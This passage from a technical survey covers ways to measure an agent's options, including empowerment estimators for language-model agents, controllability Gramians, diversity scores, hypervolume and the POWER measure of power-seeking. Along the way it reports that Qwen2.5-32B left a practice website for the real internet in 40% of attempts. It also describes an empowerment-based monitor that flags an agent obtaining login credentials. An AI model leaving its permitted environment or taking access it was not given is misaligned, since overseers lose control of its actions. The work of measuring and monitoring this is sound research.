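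In their formal version, the agent draws a skill Z at random in the starting state s₀ and follows it. S₊ is the state at a random later time. A discount factor, γ, sets how far ahead this is likely to be (about 100 steps on average if γ is 0.99). For a policy π that can carry out all the skills,

effective empowerment: E_eff(π, s₀) = I(Z; S₊ | s₀)

potential empowerment: E_pot(s₀) = max over π of E_eff(π, s₀)

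The grid agents in the previous section show how much potential and effective control can differ. Because the grid has no noise, the entropy of an agent's final cell equals the information its moves carry about that cell. Starting from the centre, this is 3.54 bits for the random agent and 0.11 for the habitual one, out of a possible 3.70. An obstacle would lower the potential figure, whereas a habit lowers only the effective one. A later section uses this difference to look for the cause of a fall.

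The 2005 definition is open-loop: the agent commits to a sequence of actions in advance. The version with skills is closed-loop, because each skill can react to what the agent observes. In one example, a light turns red or green at random after the agent's first step. When the light is red, the left button opens the left door and the right button opens the right door. When it is green, the buttons are swapped. If only the doors count as outcomes, any sequence chosen in advance opens each door half the time, so open-loop empowerment is zero. An agent that looks at the light can open either door at will, so its closed-loop empowerment is one bit.

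For the closed-loop case, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use directed information, a quantity that James Massey introduced in 1990 for channels with feedback:

Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁), summed over the steps t

Each term measures the information that the actions so far provide about the next state, given the states already seen. The maximum of their sum is never lower than open-loop empowerment, because a reactive agent can also commit to a sequence of actions in advance.

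For large environments, researchers train a classifier that works like DIAYN's discriminator but also uses the starting state. If it gives the correct skill a probability of q(z | s₀, s₊), the average of log₂ [q(z | s₀, s₊) / p(z)] can't exceed the effective empowerment, and it equals it only if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose there are 16 equally likely skills and the classifier always gives the correct one a probability of one half. The estimate is then log₂ (0.5 × 16) = 3 bits, so the true figure lies between 3 bits and the maximum of 4. This gives a chain:

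estimate ≤ effective empowerment ≤ potential empowerment

A low estimate can therefore mean that the classifier is poor, that the agent's skills are poor, or that the state gives the agent little control over outcomes. A high estimate is more informative, but only on data held out from training, because a classifier that has memorised its training examples can produce an estimate above the true value.

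### Estimating empowerment from learned skills

Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), the method that produced the house-building Crafter agents in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, turns this chain into a training procedure. In each episode, a policy trained to reach states with high potential empowerment runs for 100 steps, and the state it reaches becomes s₀. A second policy then follows a randomly drawn skill for the rest of the episode. A classifier learns to distinguish that skill from randomly drawn alternatives, and the second policy receives more reward the easier its skill is to identify. The average value of eight random skills from s₀ estimates the potential empowerment there, and the first policy receives that estimate as its reward.

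SEE differs from DIAYN in learning skills from many starting states and in restricting what the classifier can use. The classifier scores a skill z by

z · [φ(s₊) − φ(s₀)] / 0.1

where φ is a learned summary of a state. Two skills count as different only if they move this summary in different directions, which discourages skills that differ in nothing but a twitch.

Ji and colleagues tested SEE in Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter, and in two simulated physical settings: one with a four-legged "ant" and a ball, and BuilderBench, which has a gripper and three cubes. They compared SEE with two earlier methods that estimate open-loop empowerment. VIM trains a network to predict the action sequence from its result. LatentGCE learns a simplified linear model of the world, whose capacity has a known formula.

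| Test | What counts as the outcome | SEE | VIM and LatentGCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic | 12 features of the inventory | Unlocks 7 to 8 of 22 achievements per episode | Not run |
| Ant | All 42 features of ant and ball | Walks to the centre, from which its skills fan out | Barely move |
| AntSoccer | Position of the ball | Walks to the ball, then kicks it in different directions | Do not reliably approach the ball |
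| BuilderBench | Positions of the three cubes | Settles beside the cubes, then knocks them in different directions | Disturb the cubes but do not stay near them |

The Craftax figure comes after a billion training steps with no reward from the game. The best published result for other methods that explore without such a reward was about 5.5 achievements after the same amount of training. Both ant tests use the same arena. When the researchers changed the outcome from all 42 features to the ball's position, the most empowered place moved from the centre to wherever the ball was.

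The comparison with the earlier methods is less decisive than it looks in the table. Neither method had complete public code, so the team wrote its own versions. On two simple problems, a pendulum and a ball in a box, the team's LatentGCE found the right high-empowerment states and its VIM did not, as earlier researchers had reported. This makes errors in the team's versions less likely, though settings that work for a pendulum may not work for an ant. The team also trained VIM only three times, compared with five times each for SEE and LatentGCE.

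These tests judge SEE by what its agents do rather than by its estimates in bits, which can be a poor guide to behaviour. When the researchers replaced the restricted classifier with a more flexible one, the estimates in the Ant test rose while the behaviour got worse. In AntSoccer, the ball reached 280 of the arena's 576 tiles during training with the flexible classifier, compared with 539 with the standard version. In one Craftax variant, agents still unlocked many achievements although their estimated empowerment had collapsed.

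The chain of inequalities requires the skill to be independent of the starting state, so it does not strictly hold for the standard version in the physical tests either. In those tests, Ji and colleagues trained the classifier on pairs of states from anywhere in a skill's run to prevent overfitting, and the first state in a pair may already reveal the skill. In Craftax they followed the definition by copying states and starting new random skills from them. An evaluator could use SEE to find where an agent has the most control, but shouldn't treat a change of half a bit as a precise measurement.

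### Estimating empowerment for language-model agents

A language-model agent reads and writes text, and two different sentences may describe the same state. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner present EELMA, a method designed for this case. It uses records of what the agent observed and did, and needs no goals or rewards.

EELMA first converts each observation and action into a list of numbers with a pretrained text model. It then trains two scoring functions to pick out the observation that really came later from decoys taken from other records. One function has only the current observation to go on, and the other also has the agent's action. If the action makes the real future easier to pick out, the action had some influence on it. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores:

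Ê = average of [score(o, a, o₊) − score(o, o₊)]

where o is the current observation, a the action and o₊ the later observation. With perfect training, the difference equals log [P(o₊ | o, a) / P(o₊ | o)], and its average is the mutual information between the action and the future, given the present.

This is effective empowerment, but narrower than in SEE because it covers only the next action. The values are mostly below one bit and aren't comparable with SEE's.

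Each scoring function gives a lower bound on its own, but the estimate is the difference between the two bounds, so it can be too high or too low. Each score also contains an unknown offset, and the offsets cancel only with ideal training and a very large number of decoys. In the grid test, EELMA's average estimate was 0.149 bits, while direct calculation gave 0.134. Some of its estimates for single actions are negative, although true mutual information, averaged over actions, cannot be.

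Song and colleagues tested EELMA on three five-by-five grids with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which disks are moved between rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Their version has four disks and three rods, which allow 81 arrangements. They generated 800 records, using GPT-4o-mini as the agent on the grids and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the puzzle. EELMA's ranking of states agreed well with direct calculation, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94 (1 would mean an identical order). The direct calculation is also an estimate, because it counts transitions in recorded play. Empowerment was lowest where fixed boxes enclosed the agent, higher where fixed boxes left a way out, and highest where the agent could push the boxes.

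Tests with paraphrased observations gave mixed results. On the grid, a direct count that treats every new sentence as a new state had a typical error of 0.302 bits, against 0.048 for EELMA. On the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers report typical errors of 0.438 bits for the direct count and 0.127 for EELMA. But they also report that EELMA's average on the puzzle fell to 0.025 bits with paraphrased text, compared with 0.295 from the direct calculation on unparaphrased states. A gap that large is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.127, and the researchers acknowledge that EELMA gets substantially worse on this puzzle. An evaluator who changed the wording of an environment's messages could see the estimate fall this much even if the agent hadn't changed.

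The researchers also made the games harder, with four to seven boxes on a four-by-four grid and three to five disks in the puzzle. They used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to estimate the maximum empowerment for each version. As the games grew, effective empowerment fell relative to this maximum, and rewards fell with it. The moves were still available, so the widening gap suggests that the agents became worse at using them. Changing only the agent had similar effects. Removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting lowered effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

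### Does empowerment measure general capability?

Song and colleagues propose that effective empowerment can stand in for an agent's general capability. If so, evaluators could compare agents without writing thousands of tasks. The theoretical argument, which they adapt from earlier work by Vivek Myers and colleagues, has the form

√E ≤ (β / e) · J

where E is effective empowerment, J is the agent's expected reward averaged over possible goals (including a bonus for varied actions), β measures how strongly the agent prefers better actions, and e is 2.718. A highly empowered agent must therefore earn a good average reward. The result assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over the states, so that no state is more likely to be valuable than another. It also assumes that the agent can reach every state and that it chooses actions more often the more reward they bring.

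*The Geometry of Empowerment* proves a similar bound for potential empowerment and shows how much it depends on the assumption that rewards are spread uniformly. Real tasks don't meet this assumption. For example, most arrangements of an office's files are useless, and a few are what someone wants. When rewards favour some states over others, an agent can have very high empowerment and gain almost nothing from it. The same can happen in continuous environments, where an agent may have any number of distinguishable skills that all end in nearly the same place.

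Even with uniform rewards, the bound does not rank states correctly. In one example from the same paper, an agent in one state can reach either of two places very reliably. From another state, it can aim for any of three places but sometimes ends up at the wrong one. The first state has more empowerment, but the second lets the agent collect more reward on average once it learns where the reward is.

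Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a starker case, in which a robot chooses how to help a person who has one of four goals and three steps to act. If the robot hands over a board of seven switches that affect nothing else, the person can flip one switch or none at each step. This gives 8 possibilities per step and 9 bits in all, but the person cannot reach any of the goals. If the robot instead makes all four goals attainable, the person can choose which goal to reach and when, or reach none. This gives only 13 possible paths, or 3.70 bits, so a robot that maximised the person's empowerment would hand over the switches.

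This example is built to make empowerment fail, so a further test used 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was somebody's goal. Each environment had 50 states, with eight actions and five outcomes per state. The rank correlation between a state's empowerment and a score that rises with the average chance of attaining a goal was 0.58. Empowerment was therefore a fair guide to attainable goals when every controllable outcome was useful to somebody, but not a substitute for measuring them.

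The evidence from language models is also mixed. Song and colleagues tested four models released in 2024 and 2025 in WebArena, a set of realistic practice websites. In three of the four domains, the rank correlation between effective empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. On the shopping site the relationship was flat, perhaps because the tasks there depended more on reasoning about prices than on getting to the right page. Over all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was only 0.39, but simpler measures of variety, such as the entropy of the pages visited, reached at most 0.16.

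The reward in these comparisons is worth less the more steps an agent takes, and empowerment appears less closely related to plain success rates. On the Reddit tasks, OpenAI's o3 completed 17% and GPT-4o-mini completed 5%, yet their empowerment was about the same, at 0.39 and 0.42 bits. GPT-4o completed 14% and scored 0.71 bits. Qwen2.5-32B scored about the same as o3 and GPT-4o-mini, partly because it left the practice site for the real internet in 40% of its attempts. Those pages made its outcomes more varied without helping with any task.

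The same problem appeared in τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests with software tools. On airline requests, the empowerment of three Qwen2.5 models rose with their size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did their rewards. On retail requests, the order was reversed. The models completed only 3% to 7% of those tasks, and the smaller ones invented many kinds of invalid tool call. Each kind produced its own error message, so their actions influenced what came next without being useful.

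Effective empowerment also depends on the goals an evaluator assigns. An agent that always took the same action in each state would score zero, however skilled it was. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that if an agent follows a fixed plan for each goal, its actions carry only as much information as its trajectory reveals about which goal it has. With four equally likely goals, that is at most two bits. An evaluator comparing two language models should therefore give them the same mix of tasks, since a model given more varied tasks could appear to have more control.

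A more modest use is to flag moments when an agent gains access to something. In a modified version of WebArena's shop-administration site, agents had to find a username and password and log in before starting their tasks. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in during 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.27 bits, against −0.09 for invalid ones. Most of the evidence comes from passwords, since the gap for usernames alone was not statistically significant. EELMA had no labels for which actions mattered, so a monitor built this way could flag a login that nobody had thought to list in advance. Someone would still have to decide whether the agent should have had the password.

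## Measuring the volume and spread of a set of policies

Counting works when options are separate, like the cells of a grid. It works less well when options vary continuously, like the angles of a robot arm, or when some are much more alike than others, as policies in a trained population may be. In these cases researchers often measure a volume instead, such as the volume of the states a machine can reach, of the space its policies' behaviours span, or of the scores they achieve. All of these measures can miss the loss of an option, and some can fall when no option has been lost.

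### The states a machine can reach

Suppose a puck slides on a frictionless track, and a motor can push it forwards or backwards. Its state consists of its position and its velocity. At each step, the position changes by the current velocity, and the motor changes the velocity by an amount u. Control engineers write such a linear system as

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ

where A describes how the state changes by itself and B describes the effect of the motor. With unlimited force, the puck could reach any combination of position and velocity within two steps, however weak its motor. Engineers therefore set an energy budget, usually one unit, with energy defined as the sum of the squared inputs.

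Starting from rest at the origin, the states the puck can reach within this budget fill an ellipse (in more dimensions, an ellipsoid). The controllability Gramian, a matrix that adds up the effects of pushes at different times, determines its shape. Over N steps it is

W = BBᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ + … + (Aᴺ⁻¹B)(Aᴺ⁻¹B)ᵀ

Here B is the effect of a push at the last step, AB the effect of a push one step earlier, and so on. Sato (2025) explains in *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention* that the ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant of W. In two dimensions the area is π√(det W).

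A push at the last step changes only the puck's velocity, so B = (0, 1). A push one step earlier changes position and velocity by one unit each, and a push two steps earlier changes position by two units and velocity by one.

| Steps | Gramian W (by rows) | Determinant | Reachable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 1), (1, 2) | 1 | 3.14 |
| 3 | (5, 3), (3, 3) | 6 | 7.70 |

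If the motor loses half its strength, the three-step area falls from 7.70 to 1.92. Counting states would miss this loss, because the puck can reach infinitely many before and after. The traditional test of controllability would miss it too, because, as *Controllability-Constrained Deep Network Models for Enhanced Control of Dynamical Systems* (2023) explains, it only checks whether the inputs can move the state in every direction. Sato points out that a large network may pass such a test and still need so much energy that nobody could control it in practice. The volume is therefore closer to measuring executable options, while the yes-or-no test is closer to measuring available ones.

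However, very different machines can have the same volume. The Gramian's eigenvalues show how easily the system moves in each of its main directions, and their product is the determinant. Eigenvalues of 1 and 1 give the same determinant as eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01. Moving one unit in a direction with eigenvalue λ takes 1/λ units of energy, so in its harder direction the second machine needs 100 units of energy to move as far as the first machine moves with one. *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros, 2014) lists the smallest eigenvalue as a worst-case measure. An evaluator should report it alongside the volume.

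They also prove that the logarithm of the determinant has diminishing returns. Adding a motor to a machine increases the logarithm at least as much as adding it to a machine that has the same motors plus others. Conversely, losing a motor reduces the logarithm at least as much when fewer of the others remain, which matters for detecting loss. If the puck had two identical motors, the failure of one would halve its reachable area, and the failure of the second would reduce the area to zero.

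An agent can still have options when the volume is zero. After one step, the puck can reach a range of velocities but its position can't have changed yet, so the ellipse is a flat line. *Determinant Dynamics under Low-Rank Perturbations* (2026) uses the pseudodeterminant, the product of the non-zero eigenvalues, to measure the volume within the directions that remain. The pseudodeterminant can rise when the agent loses a direction. A machine with eigenvalues of 4 and 0.01 has a determinant of 0.04, but if it loses its weak direction, its pseudodeterminant is 4. The two values aren't comparable because 0.04 describes an area and 4 describes a length. Comparisons are valid only when the number of dimensions is the same.

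For a non-linear machine, engineers can calculate a Gramian from a linear approximation around the current state. The result describes only small movements near that state.

### From volume to bits

The Gramian also connects volume to empowerment. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, note that the channel capacity of continuous variables is unknown except in a few special cases. One is the Gaussian linear channel, in which the outcome is a linear function of the actions plus bell-curve noise. If the noise has one unit of variance in every direction, the capacity in bits is

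C = max ½ Σ log₂(1 + λᵢpᵢ), where the pᵢ add up to P

P is the total power the agent can spend, pᵢ is the part it spends on direction i, and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Gramian. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues use this formula, with natural logarithms, to calculate empowerment in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023). They call the λᵢ singular values of the matrix that turns actions into states, but the standard formula uses the squares of those singular values, which are the Gramian's eigenvalues.

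Water-filling finds the best division of power by giving power to the strongest direction first and including weaker ones only when the budget is large enough. With a very large budget, the directions receive almost equal shares, and the capacity is close to log₂√(det W) plus a constant that depends on the budget and the number of dimensions. Halving the reachable volume then reduces the capacity by one bit, as halving the number of reachable cells does on the grid.

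Over three steps, the puck's eigenvalues are 7.16 and 0.84. With a power of 100, its capacity is 6.96 bits. Halving the motor's strength cuts the reachable area to a quarter and the capacity to 5.01 bits, a loss of almost two bits. With the original motor and a power of 1, all the power goes to the stronger direction and the capacity is 1.51 bits. If the puck then lost its weaker direction completely, the area would fall to zero but the capacity would not change. Reports of empowerment for a machine like this should state the power budget, since faults in weak directions don't affect it at low power.

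Tiomkin and colleagues assume that the agent's actions are weak, because an agent with unlimited force could reach any state in a controllable system. In one simulation, a controller could apply a torque of at most one newton-metre to the pivot of a hanging pendulum. It repeatedly chose the action that led to the state with the highest capacity over the next half-second. After about 13 seconds of swinging, the pendulum reached the upright position and stayed there, without any reward for doing so. Near the top, gravity amplifies small pushes. The calculation thus finds states where a little effort has a large effect, which may differ from the states where a strong agent has the most options.

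### Determinants of a population

Measuring the volume of a set of policies requires coordinates, which researchers can create by describing how each policy behaves, scoring the similarity of each pair from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and arranging the scores in a matrix K. The similarity function must let each policy be drawn as an arrow of length 1, with the cosine of the angle between two arrows equal to the similarity of their policies. The determinant of K is the square of the volume of the box that the arrows span, and it is 1 if all the arrows are at right angles to each other and 0 if the box is flat.

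Suppose two of three policies have a similarity of 0.9 and the third is unrelated to both:

K = (1, 0.9, 0), (0.9, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

The determinant is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The arrows of two of the three policies point in almost the same direction, so the box is thin.

In 2020, Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues built a training method called Diversity via Determinants on this idea. It gives every policy the same sample of states and compares the actions they choose. It then trains the whole population to increase a combination of total reward and the determinant of the similarity matrix.

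Average distance is a simpler measure than the determinant, but it can be higher when policies are clustered. If four policies lie on a line from 0 to 1, with two at each end, the average distance between pairs is 0.67. Spacing them evenly lowers the average to 0.56. The determinant is higher for the evenly spaced policies, because it is zero whenever two policies are identical.

The determinant's sensitivity to duplicates is useful in training but misleading for detecting lost options. Two unrelated policies have a determinant of 1. Adding an exact copy of either one reduces the determinant to 0, even though the agent can still do everything it could before.

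Removing a policy never lowers the determinant. Removing one of three unrelated policies leaves it at 1. In the example above, removing the unrelated policy leaves the determinant at 0.19, although the population has lost its only real alternative, and removing one of the two similar policies raises it to 1. An evaluator can therefore use the determinant to compare populations of the same size, but not to detect whether a population has lost members.

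One remedy is to add 1 to every eigenvalue of K before multiplying them, much as the capacity formula does. Removing a policy then always lowers the product. The product is 4 for two unrelated policies and 8 for three. But adding a copy of one of the two policies to the pair gives 6, so the copy counts as part of a new option.

### The Vendi Score

The Vendi Score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng proposed in a paper published in 2023, uses the same matrix but gives an effective number, meaning the number of equally common, wholly distinct items that would produce the same score. To calculate it for n policies, one divides K by n, so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, and treats them as shares:

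Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

In the example with two similar policies, the eigenvalues of K are 1.9, 1 and 0.1. Dividing them by three gives shares of 0.633, 0.333 and 0.033. Their entropy is 0.769 (with natural logarithms), and e to the power 0.769 is about 2.16, so the three policies are about as diverse as 2.16 unrelated ones. This number is easier to interpret than the determinant, which is 0.19.

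| Population | Count | Determinant | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated policies | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Two unrelated policies and a copy of one | 3 | 0 | 1.89 |
| Two unrelated policies and 98 copies of one | 100 | 0 | 1.06 |
| Two policies with a similarity of 0.9, and one unrelated | 3 | 0.19 | 2.16 |
| Three unrelated policies | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |

The Vendi Score falls from 3 to 2 when one of three unrelated policies disappears, a loss the determinant does not detect. Adding a copy of one of two unrelated policies also changes the score much less than it changes the determinant. The score still falls from 2 to 1.89, though, and it approaches 1 as more copies of that policy are added, because it depends on how common each behaviour is as well as on which behaviours exist.

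Whether this is a fault depends on what the population represents. If the items are a sample of what an agent does, a shift from an even split between two behaviours to 99 cases of one and one of the other narrows the options it exercises. If they are stored policies, any of which the agent can run on request, copies do not change its options. In that case, an evaluator can remove duplicates before computing the score or divide each policy's weight among its copies. In the second row of the table, the score returns to 2 if the original and its copy each get a quarter of the weight and the other policy gets half.

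### Volumes of scores

An evaluator may care more about the results policies achieve than about how they behave. Suppose a delivery robot has three policies, scored on speed and battery life: (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4). One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. None of these three dominates another, so together they form the Pareto front, which is the set of policies in a population that no other policy in it dominates.

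Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible scores such a front covers. Janmohamed, Pierrot and Cully (2023), in *Improving the Data Efficiency of Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity*, define it as the volume of the points that dominate a fixed reference point and are dominated by some policy. With two objectives, this is the area covered by the rectangles between each policy and the reference point, counting overlaps once. If the reference point is (0, 0), the robot's three rectangles have areas of 4, 9 and 4. Together they cover an area of 4 for speeds from 0 to 1, 6 from 1 to 3 and 1 from 3 to 4, so the hypervolume is 11. A different reference point would give a different number, a problem that a later section covers.

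Copies of a policy don't affect hypervolume, and removing the (3, 3) policy lowers it from 11 to 7. But Felten, Gareev and colleagues (2023) warn in *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a single well-placed policy can have a larger hypervolume than a front with many policies. Here, one policy at (3.5, 3.5) would have a hypervolume of 12.25, so a robot that replaced its three policies with this one would appear to have more options.

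Hypervolume, like an ordinary task score, does not change when a set of policies loses a second way of getting the same result. Janmohamed and colleagues work with a method that avoids this by dividing behaviours into cells, as MAP-Elites does, and keeping a separate Pareto front in each. A hopping gait and a crawling gait then both count even if they are equally fast and use the same energy.

In competitive games, a policy's results depend on its opponent. David Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) represent each policy in a population by its row of payoffs against all the others. They treat the rows as points in space and call the region between them the population's gamescape, which contains every payoff profile the population could achieve by mixing its policies. Rock, paper and scissors, with one point for a win, form a triangle with an area of 2.60. If each payoff is instead the difference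 between two players' skill levels, the points lie on a straight line and the area is zero, however good the players are. Balduzzi and colleagues used the idea to design training methods that expand a population's gamescape, so that it keeps finding new strategies instead of cycling through the same ones.

A population with a larger area is not necessarily stronger. A hypothetical fourth strategy, Fumble, loses to rock and scissors by one point and to paper by ten. A population of rock, paper and Fumble has an area of 40.4, more than 15 times that of rock, paper and scissors. Yet an opponent who mixes paper and scissors can beat it on average. The best it can guarantee is an average loss of a third of a point per game, whereas playing rock, paper and scissors in equal proportions guarantees a draw on average. Duplicate strategies can also inflate the area. Adding a second rock to rock, paper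 and scissors raises it to 3.35, because the payoffs against rock then count twice. In 2023, Jian Yao and colleagues proved more generally that a population can become more diverse by existing measures without getting closer to an unbeatable mixture of strategies.

### Combining measures in quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search, the family of methods that includes MAP-Elites, looks for policies or designs that are both good and different from one another. Its standard combined measure, the QD-score, adds up the quality of the best solution in each filled cell. Two cells with solutions of quality 60 and 40 give a QD-score of 100, and so do ten cells with solutions of quality 10 each. A fall in the QD-score may therefore mean that cells have emptied or that the solutions in them have become worse.

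Recent studies report several measures together. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 methods by coverage, Vendi Score, QD-score and a quality-weighted Vendi Score, which is the Vendi Score multiplied by average quality. In one test, the methods must produce images that match a text prompt but vary in seven visual features. Each of the three methods below led on at least one measure.

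| Method | Coverage (%) | Vendi Score | QD-score (thousands) | Quality-weighted Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominated Novelty Search | 10.2 | 1.38 | −11.27 | 0 |
| SQUAD | 6.0 | 1.83 | 2.55 | 151.3 |
| SSoM | 3.7 | 1.61 | 3.08 | 18.7 |

Dominated Novelty Search filled the most cells, but its images varied less by the Vendi Score, and many had negative quality. Filling a cell with such an image lowers the QD-score. SSoM, one of the methods that Lin and colleagues propose, had the highest QD-score because that measure uses only the best image in each cell. The quality-weighted Vendi Score instead uses the average quality of the whole population, which the figures imply was about 12 for SSoM and 83 for SQUAD. The comparison isn't entirely like for like, because Lin and colleagues ran their own methods but took the other results from a 2025 paper by Saeed Hedayatian and Stefanos Nikolaidis,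 who developed SQUAD.

The measures agree when a population collapses completely. In a second test, the methods had to produce varied recreations of a picture from coloured circles. One method filled only one of 1,000 cells and had a Vendi Score of 1.00. Its solutions had an average quality of 60.3, compared with 83.4 for the best method, so quality alone would have shown that the method was mediocre but not that its solutions were all alike.

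### The effect of high dimension

A volume is more informative than a count when options are continuous, when they can weaken without disappearing, or when many are near-duplicates. These advantages fade as the number of dimensions grows, because a volume is a product of sizes in different directions. If a machine has 100 state variables and its reach shrinks by 10% in every direction, the reachable volume falls to about one 38,000th of its former size. The volume would fall by the same amount if the machine kept its full reach in 99 directions and lost almost all of it in the last, so it can't be used to tell a slight overall weakening from the loss of one direction.

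Determinants likewise shrink as a population grows. If every pair of 50 policies has a similarity of 0.5, the determinant is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is easy to mistake for zero. Sato and Summers and colleagues use the logarithm of the determinant partly because such small numbers cause numerical errors. The same population has a Vendi Score of 13.5. The Vendi Score works better for large populations because it is based on an average over the eigenvalues instead of their product.

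Neither measure is reliable if the similarities are wrong. A common formula gives two policies a similarity of exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between their descriptions. If the policies differ by 0.5 on a single feature, their similarity is 0.88. If they differ by 0.5 on each of 100 features, it is about 0.000004. With enough features, almost every policy appears unrelated to every other, the Vendi Score approaches the plain count, and the determinant approaches 1. Researchers can divide the distance by a larger constant, but if the constant is too large, all the policies look alike. They need to check the constant on pairs of policies that people recognise as similar or different, and then keep it fixed.

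Dividing the space into cells doesn't avoid the problem. With ten intervals per feature, seven features give ten million cells. Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, describe a simulated robot whose behaviour descriptor is its position at 30 moments, which requires a 60-dimensional grid. Most of the cells would always be empty, because the robot cannot get from one corner of the arena to the opposite one between consecutive moments. Coverage would be close to zero even for a robot that could do everything physically possible. Some methods use a fixed number of larger regions instead, but these may group together behaviours that differ in important ways.

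For a system with many dimensions, it is usually better to measure the volume only in a few features that matter for the purpose, such as the final position of a robot's hand. Sato does this for networks by calculating the Gramian only for selected target variables. Losses in other features will go unnoticed, so the choice of features belongs in the report next to the result.

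## Weighing options by the goals they could serve

A large set of options can be worth very little. A commuter who has to be at work by nine gets nothing from ten buses that leave at midnight, yet counting options would rank those buses above a single morning train. In the traditional economic view, which Foster calls indirect utility, a set is worth as much as its best option, so the train ranks first. But applying this view requires knowing what the commuter wants.

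Evaluators often don't know what an agent will have to do next, but they can work out how well its options would serve each of several possible goals and average the results.

### Preference for flexibility

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. He assumed that a set is at least as good as any of its subsets, but allowed two sets together to be strictly better than either one alone. Indirect utility rules this out, because the best member of the combined set must already belong to one of the two. Kreps proved that, under his axioms, people with such preferences behave as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. One can write the value of a set A to such a person as

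V(A) = Σ p(t) · max u(x, t)

where p(t) is the probability of taste t, u(x, t) is the value of option x to someone with that taste, and the maximum is over the options in A.

Suppose the commuter is equally likely to need to get to the office or to move a sofa tomorrow.

| Option | Value for the office | Value for the sofa |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 10 | 0 |
| Van | 4 | 8 |
| Bicycle | 6 | 0 |

The train alone is worth 5 on average and the van alone is worth 6, but together they are worth 9. Adding the bicycle leaves the value at 9, because the bicycle is never the best of the three. It is still useful as a spare, because if the train stops running, the commuter loses 2 with a bicycle and 3 without one. The formula leaves out this benefit unless the evaluator includes the chance that an option will fail.

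The result depends on which tastes are possible. If only one taste is possible, the formula reduces to indirect utility. Foster also describes a stricter ranking, in which one set offers at least as much freedom as another only if it ranks at least as high under every possible taste. If every ordering of the options is a possible taste, this ranking can compare two sets only when one contains the other. In 1995 the economist Kenneth Arrow assigned probabilities to the tastes, which makes any two sets comparable. Foster notes that when all orderings are equally likely, Arrow's method can reduce to Pattanaik and Xu's count.

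### The definition of POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, apply the same idea to reinforcement learning. In their model, a goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward that any policy can collect from state s, with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. They average this over a distribution of reward functions, with two corrections, and call the result POWER:

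POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer affect. The rewards from the next step onwards have a total weight of γ + γ² + γ³ + …, or γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The fraction in front divides by this weight, turning the total into an average reward per step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

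On the five-by-five grid, suppose each cell's reward is independent of the others and equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. If γ is close to 0, only the next step matters. The agent can choose among five cells at the centre and three in a corner, so its POWER is 0.83 at the centre and 0.75 in the corner. If γ is close to 1, the agent can walk to the best of the 25 cells and stay there, so its POWER is about 0.96 wherever it starts. In a pit with no exit, POWER is 0.5 for any γ, because an agent with no choices still receives the average reward. An evaluator should therefore compare scores here with 0.5 rather than zero.

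Turner and colleagues also prove that if an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With γ at 0.99, the four moves from the centre of the grid to a corner can change POWER by at most 0.04, although they more than halve the two-step count. When γ is high, POWER therefore changes very little in response to losses that the agent can quickly undo.

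### The cost of losing one option

Suppose an agent can move in one step to any of k end states and must then stay there. Their rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The agent picks the best one, so its POWER is the expected value of the highest reward. The probability that all k rewards are below x is xᵏ, which gives

expected best = ∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = k/(k + 1)

Going from two end states to one lowers the value from 0.667 to 0.5, a drop of 0.167. Going from ten to nine lowers it from 0.909 to 0.900, a drop of only 0.009, although a count of end states falls by one in both cases.

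In general, the average loss is 1/k × 1/(k + 1). The first factor is the probability that the lost option was the best one, and the second is the average gap between the best option and the next best. With ten options, the loss is zero for nine goals in ten and averages 0.09 for the tenth. So even when the average loss is small, the loss can be serious for someone whose goal depended on the missing option.

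The benefit of having many alternatives also depends on the distribution of rewards. Suppose each option independently has a 1% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. The expected value of the best of k options is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, so adding the tenth option raises it almost as much as adding the second.

| Measure | Loss from two options to one | Loss from ten options to nine |
|---|---|---|
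| Count | 1 | 1 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1.00 | 0.15 |
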